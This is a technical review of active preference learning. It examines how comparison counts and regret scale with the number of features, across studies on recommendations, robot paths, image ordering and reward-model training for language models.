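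| Attributes | FHDR, phases 1 and 2 | Halving without the cap | UtilityApprox, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 10 | 91 |
| 100 | 36 | 30 | About 1,100 |
| 500 | 93 | 41 | 5,989 |

Without the cap, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of $d$, but when $d$ is 500, the first questions would describe each option with dozens of attributes.

FHDR also depends on error-free answers. If the buyer wrongly says that a block doesn't matter, FHDR permanently drops its attributes. With three relevant attributes in different blocks and a 10 percent chance of this mistake on each block, the first phase would lose at least one relevant attribute 27 percent of the time. Liao and colleagues leave unreliable answers to future work.

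The "regret" in their title is a *regret ratio*, measured once, at the end. It is the value of the best option in the database minus the value of the best recommended option, divided by the value of the best option in the database. In their example with five houses, the best house is worth 0.820 to the buyer. If the learner recommends two houses worth 0.782 and 0.761, the regret ratio is 0.038/0.820, or 4.6 percent. Cumulative regret would also count the choices shown before the recommendation. A duel between houses worth 0.782 and 0.756 would add 0.051 to the average regret. FHDR shows random pairs in its first two phases, and the regret ratio doesn't count them, so a final ratio of zero doesn't limit how much value a buyer would lose by having to live with the options shown along the way.

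To check whether real people care about only a few attributes, Liao and colleagues asked 30 people which ones they had considered when comparing cars, houses and basketball players. For cars, 12 of the 30 named exactly three of the 57 attributes. For each dataset, more than 80 percent named at most five attributes, even though the basketball data had 104. People may not report accurately what influenced them, but the answers support the assumption of sparse weights.

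The same 30 people then chose a car using both FHDR and a method that first asks users to select the relevant attributes. Eighteen preferred FHDR's recommendation, eight preferred the other method's, and four found them comparable. If people were equally likely to prefer either, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 percent of the time. Every participant saw the same 57 attributes, so the study can't show whether people find the task harder as $d$ grows.

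### More features without more solutions

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) compares two ways of choosing which pair of robot paths to show a user. The entropy-based rule selects the pair for which the user's answer should reveal the most about the weights. The regret-based rule selects from paths that are each optimal under some plausible weights, and picks the pair for which mistaking one path for the other would cause the most regret.

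The simulated users answered according to the logistic curve. Each run had ten questions, and the researchers repeated every experiment 200 times. They measured *path error*, which is how much worse the learned path is than the user's best path, as a share of the best path's cost or reward.

| Task | Features | Entropy-based questions | Regret-based questions | Right answers (entropy, regret) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
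| Driving on a three-lane road | 4 | Similar final error | Similar final error | 84%, 94% |
| The same, with added features such as acceleration | More than 4 | Median error about 5% after ten questions | Mean and median near zero after eight | 92%, 96% |
| Robot crossing a site with 18 marked areas | 19 | Median zero after eight questions, mean about 15% | Nearly all runs at zero after five, mean about 5% | 99%, 99% |

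Wilde and colleagues conclude that the entropy-based rule gets worse as the number of features grows, while the regret-based rule still does well. However, the tasks also differ in other ways. For the robot, the researchers prepared only 5 to 32 candidate paths for each start and goal. Five error-free yes-or-no answers can identify one of 32 candidates, regardless of how many weights the objective has, and these users answered correctly 99 percent of the time. The small number of candidates could therefore explain why five questions were usually enough to learn an objective with 19 weights.

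The weights remained largely unknown, as the theory allows. On the robot task, both rules estimated them equally poorly, even in runs where the regret-based rule found the best path.

One experiment tested how far such knowledge carries over to new traffic situations. On the four-feature task, the path error in other situations had a correlation of 0.92 with the path error in one situation, but only 0.28 with the error in the weights. With the added features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. On the robot task, neither measure predicted the error for a new start and goal. Each of that task's weights except the one on travel time concerns a single area of the site, and a new route can cross areas that no earlier question involved.

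### A run on a worst-case instance

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, tested how loss scales, using the kind of instance that appears in lower-bound proofs. In their games, a *leader*, such as a ranger service, commits to a plan, and a *follower*, such as a poacher, responds. The follower's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, and when it has two possible responses, its choices follow the logistic curve. The leader wants to learn enough about this reward to choose a good plan.

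In the worst-case instance, the leader has $d$ actions. One of them makes the follower slightly more likely to respond as the leader wants, and the others have no effect. If the leader's payoff is at most 1, the expected shortfall of its final plan after $T$ rounds is at least

$$\frac{1}{44}\sqrt{\frac dT}$$

for the hardest position of the useful action, provided that $d\ge32$ and $T\ge4d$. Bergerault and colleagues ran their own algorithm 16 times for each position and report that its shortfall scales at a similar rate. They describe the run as a sanity check, because no experiment with one algorithm can confirm a bound on all algorithms.

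The instance also limits what the run could have shown. In the proof, the follower's only nonzero weight is $\frac12\sqrt{d/T}$, so the useful action matters less the longer the game lasts. A leader that ignores every response then has a shortfall of at most $\frac18\sqrt{d/T}$, since the logistic curve's slope never exceeds 1/4. For 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, the worst-case shortfall of any algorithm lies between 0.0023 and 0.0125. If the experiment sets the weight as the proof does, a shortfall that grows like $\sqrt d$ follows from the set-up and is weak evidence about the algorithm.

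An experiment with fixed weights would be more informative, because $d$ could vary while the useful action kept the same effect. The paper's high-probability guarantee for the algorithm is of order $d/\sqrt T$, a factor of $\sqrt d$ above the lower bound, and the experiment could show which of these two rates better describes the algorithm's behaviour.

Their other experiments show when it helps to choose questions actively. In a simulated national park with 23 patrol plans, 23 poaching sites and three features, a leader that chose its plans actively did about as well as every alternative or better, on average over 50 runs. In a game with one unknown weight, only one of the leader's actions revealed anything about that weight. The advantage of active over random choice grew with the number of uninformative actions, although $d$ stayed at 1. Active choice can therefore matter a lot in a low-dimensional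 problem if informative questions are rare.

### Sorting images by age

*Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* (Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2024) presents GURO, an algorithm for sorting a whole collection with as few comparisons as possible. GURO selects the pair whose predicted answer probabilities are most uncertain. In the first task, it sorted 200 chest X-rays by patient age, using 35 features from a neural network and simulated answers from a logistic model. The table shows the share of pairs in the wrong order, averaged over 100 runs.

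| Comparisons | Random pairs | GURO | CoLSTIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 19% | 16% | 19% |
| 200 | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| About 1,060 | 5% | 4% | 9% |

Active questions have a real but small advantage, which after 35 comparisons is within the margin of error of three to four percentage points. CoLSTIM, one of the duel algorithms that GINOP outperformed in simulation, ends up performing worse than random pairs. It is designed to keep its regret low, so it compares options that are probably among the best and learns less about the order of the rest.

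The second task used real people's judgements of which of two actors looks older. It had 6,072 photographs with 75 features each, and the algorithms could draw 50,000 comparisons from a pool of 110,349. A model that scores each photograph by a weighted sum of its features improved quickly at first, then stopped improving. Bergström and colleagues attribute this to features that are good enough for a rough ordering but miss finer differences.

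A larger model added a separate correction for each photograph, to capture whatever the features missed. It improved as quickly as the first model and didn't level off, but it has 6,147 unknown numbers instead of 75. The rule for choosing pairs made a large difference to the larger model and a modest difference to the smaller one.

After 10,000 comparisons of 3,000 photographs, the researchers added the other 3,072. Error then rose sharply for TrueSkill, a rating system that learns a separate score for each photograph, but barely rose for the model that used only features.

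Real choices may thus have no single correct $d$. A learner with too few features makes mistakes that more data can't remove, and if the same kinds of options keep coming up, those mistakes add regret in proportion to $T$. A learner with more features can avoid these mistakes but has more weights to learn. The theorems that bound regret by a function of $d$ assume that the right weights exist, so they cover only the regret from learning them.

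### Judging a car's driving on five criteria

A driving experiment in *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) also tests that assumption. Fifty people each compared all ten pairs of five simulated driving policies, A to E. They compared each pair overall and on five criteria, judging which policy was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to cause a collision. Policy C won overall and under each of nine ways of weighting the criteria.

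The researchers used the answers on the separate criteria to design two mixtures of the policies. A mixture picks one of the five policies at random, follows it for 18 time steps, and then picks again. In a second round with 41 people, 66 percent preferred one mixture, made up mostly of E and C, to policy C, but 71 percent preferred C to the other mixture.

If a policy's value were a weighted sum of its scores on the criteria, and a mixture's scores were the averages of its parts' scores, no mixture could be worth more than the best policy in it. The successful mixture is therefore evidence against an objective that is linear in these criteria. The evidence isn't strong, because the researchers tried two mixtures, and doubling the reported p-value of 0.0298 to allow for this gives 0.06.

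The experiment always used five criteria, so it doesn't show how learning changes with their number. In the same paper's theory, every pair of policies has its own unknown probability on each criterion, so the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of criteria and to the square of the number of policies. Learning a weighted sum takes far fewer comparisons when there are many policies, because each answer gives information about every policy.

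Participants also rated how important each criterion was to them. The average weights ranged from 0.18 to 0.22, close to the equal weights that produce the $\sqrt d$ lower bound. Liao and colleagues' survey suggests much sparser objectives. The two findings are compatible because the average weights can be nearly equal when each person cares mainly about one or two criteria. People may also treat five criteria chosen by a researcher differently from 57 attributes in a database.

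### Which comparisons people get wrong

Measuring how often people contradict themselves requires giving them the same choice more than once or comparing many people's answers to it. The data on actors' ages don't allow this, because no pair of photographs appears twice. Economists have studied inconsistency more directly. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that people find two options hard to compare when each is much better than the other in some respects. In experiments on choices between options with several attributes, between lotteries, and between payments at different times, a model based on this idea explains a large share of the variation in inconsistency from one problem to another.

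None of the three standard answer models fits this result well. An error-free chooser is never inconsistent, except in ties. A chooser who errs at a fixed rate is equally inconsistent on every problem. The Bradley–Terry model comes closer because its error rate varies, but that rate depends only on the gap in value, so trade-offs have no separate effect.

In the first example, route C beats route D by 0.04 because its advantage of 0.36 on speed slightly outweighs its disadvantage of 0.32 on ease. If two routes are equally easy and one is faster by 0.067, the gap in value is also 0.04, so a Bradley–Terry driver picks the worse route 49 percent of the time in both cases. A real driver might hesitate between C and D, but would hardly ever choose a route that is slower and no easier.

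One simple way to measure the trade-off is to divide the gap in value by the sum of the advantages on both sides. This ratio is 0.04/0.68, or 0.06, for C and D, and 1 for the second pair. If errors depend on the ratio, they also depend on $d$ in a different way. Suppose that two options differ on $d$ attributes, and each attribute favours one of them by 0.5, at random:

| Attributes | Average gap in value | Bradley–Terry error at that gap | Average ratio of gap to advantages |
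|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 2% | 0.08 |

The Bradley–Terry chooser becomes more reliable as the number of attributes $d$ increases, because the gap between the options grows like $\sqrt d$. A chooser whose errors depend on the ratio of that gap to the advantages on both sides becomes less reliable, because those advantages grow like $d$. An experiment that asked people to compare options on 5, 10 and 20 attributes could distinguish the two, and would show whether theorems based on the Bradley–Terry model understate regret for objectives with many attributes.

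This also affects the lower-bound proof that regret grows like $\sqrt{dT}$ under Bradley–Terry choices, which compares options that differ on a single attribute. If errors came only from trade-offs, people would answer those questions correctly. But the adversary could add two attributes with large, equal weights, and make one option much better on the first and the other option better by the same amount on the second. These advantages cancel, so the small difference on the original attribute decides which option is better. If reliability then falls in proportion to the gap, the same calculation again gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{dT}$.

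### Choosing which answers to compare in language-model training

Developers of language models pay for each comparison, so several groups have tested whether actively choosing which pairs of answers to compare reduces the number of comparisons needed. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compares sampling strategies with different amounts of human feedback and finds that, when labels are scarce, adaptive strategies learn preferences more efficiently than random sampling, which selects many redundant pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) chooses pairs using an objective from experimental design theory. It reports consistent improvements over earlier methods in reward model accuracy and in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model selects one.

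*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports a less favourable result for active selection in experiments with on-policy DPO. The active method first selects for uncertainty in the policy, then filters by the difference in reward between the two answers. The baseline picks at random and gets the same number of labels. The paper suggests that random choice might do well because answers from a strong current model may already form a rich pool that suits the training.

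A small calculation shows how much room there is for improvement. Suppose that each pair of answers differs on just one of $d$ features, and that feature $i$ is at issue in a share $p_i$ of the pairs that the reward model will have to judge. If it is at issue in a share $q_i$ of the $n$ labelled pairs, the squared-error formula for fixed datasets becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Random pairs from the same source have $q_i=p_i$, which gives $d/n$. The best choice makes $q_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$ and gives $(\sum_i\sqrt{p_i})^2/n$. If all features come up equally often, this is also $d/n$, so active choice gains nothing. If the second feature comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, the developer needs 33 percent fewer labels than with random pairs when there are 100 features, and 56 percent fewer when there are 4,096. These savings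 assume that the developer knows the frequencies in advance, but practical methods have to estimate what is informative as they go.

An active method can improve much more on random pairs when those pairs come from a source with poor coverage of the answers that matter. On-policy training already improves coverage, so an active method has less to add. This could explain why the experiments disagree, but testing it directly would require running the same active method on both an on-policy pool and a pool with poor coverage.

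Active methods also have difficulty estimating uncertainty in large models. With a linear head on fixed features, a developer can calculate how much each comparison would reduce the uncertainty. For a deep reward model, many methods replace the network with a simpler approximation around its current weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field from a statistical perspective, notes that the quality of these approximations has not been fully studied. A method that misjudges the uncertainty could request labels for the wrong pairs and do worse than random selection.

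*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses one model to estimate rewards and select the pairs, then trains a separate, standard Bradley–Terry reward model on the resulting dataset and scores it on a public benchmark, RewardBench 2. It also fine-tunes a language model on the same data with DPO. This is a useful check on whether the pairs are useful in general, and not only to the model that selected them.

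To measure how the number of labels needed grows with $d$, an experimenter could take the features from one trained network, compress them to 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, and train a linear head on each version with increasing numbers of labels. The experimenter would need to compare each head's accuracy with the best that head could reach with unlimited data, because a narrow head may be limited by its features rather than its labels. If the squared error is proportional to $d/n$, the widest head should need 64 times as many labels as the narrowest to get equally close to its own limit. The active-selection experiments described here don't test this prediction for trained reward models, because they compare active and random choice at the same budget.
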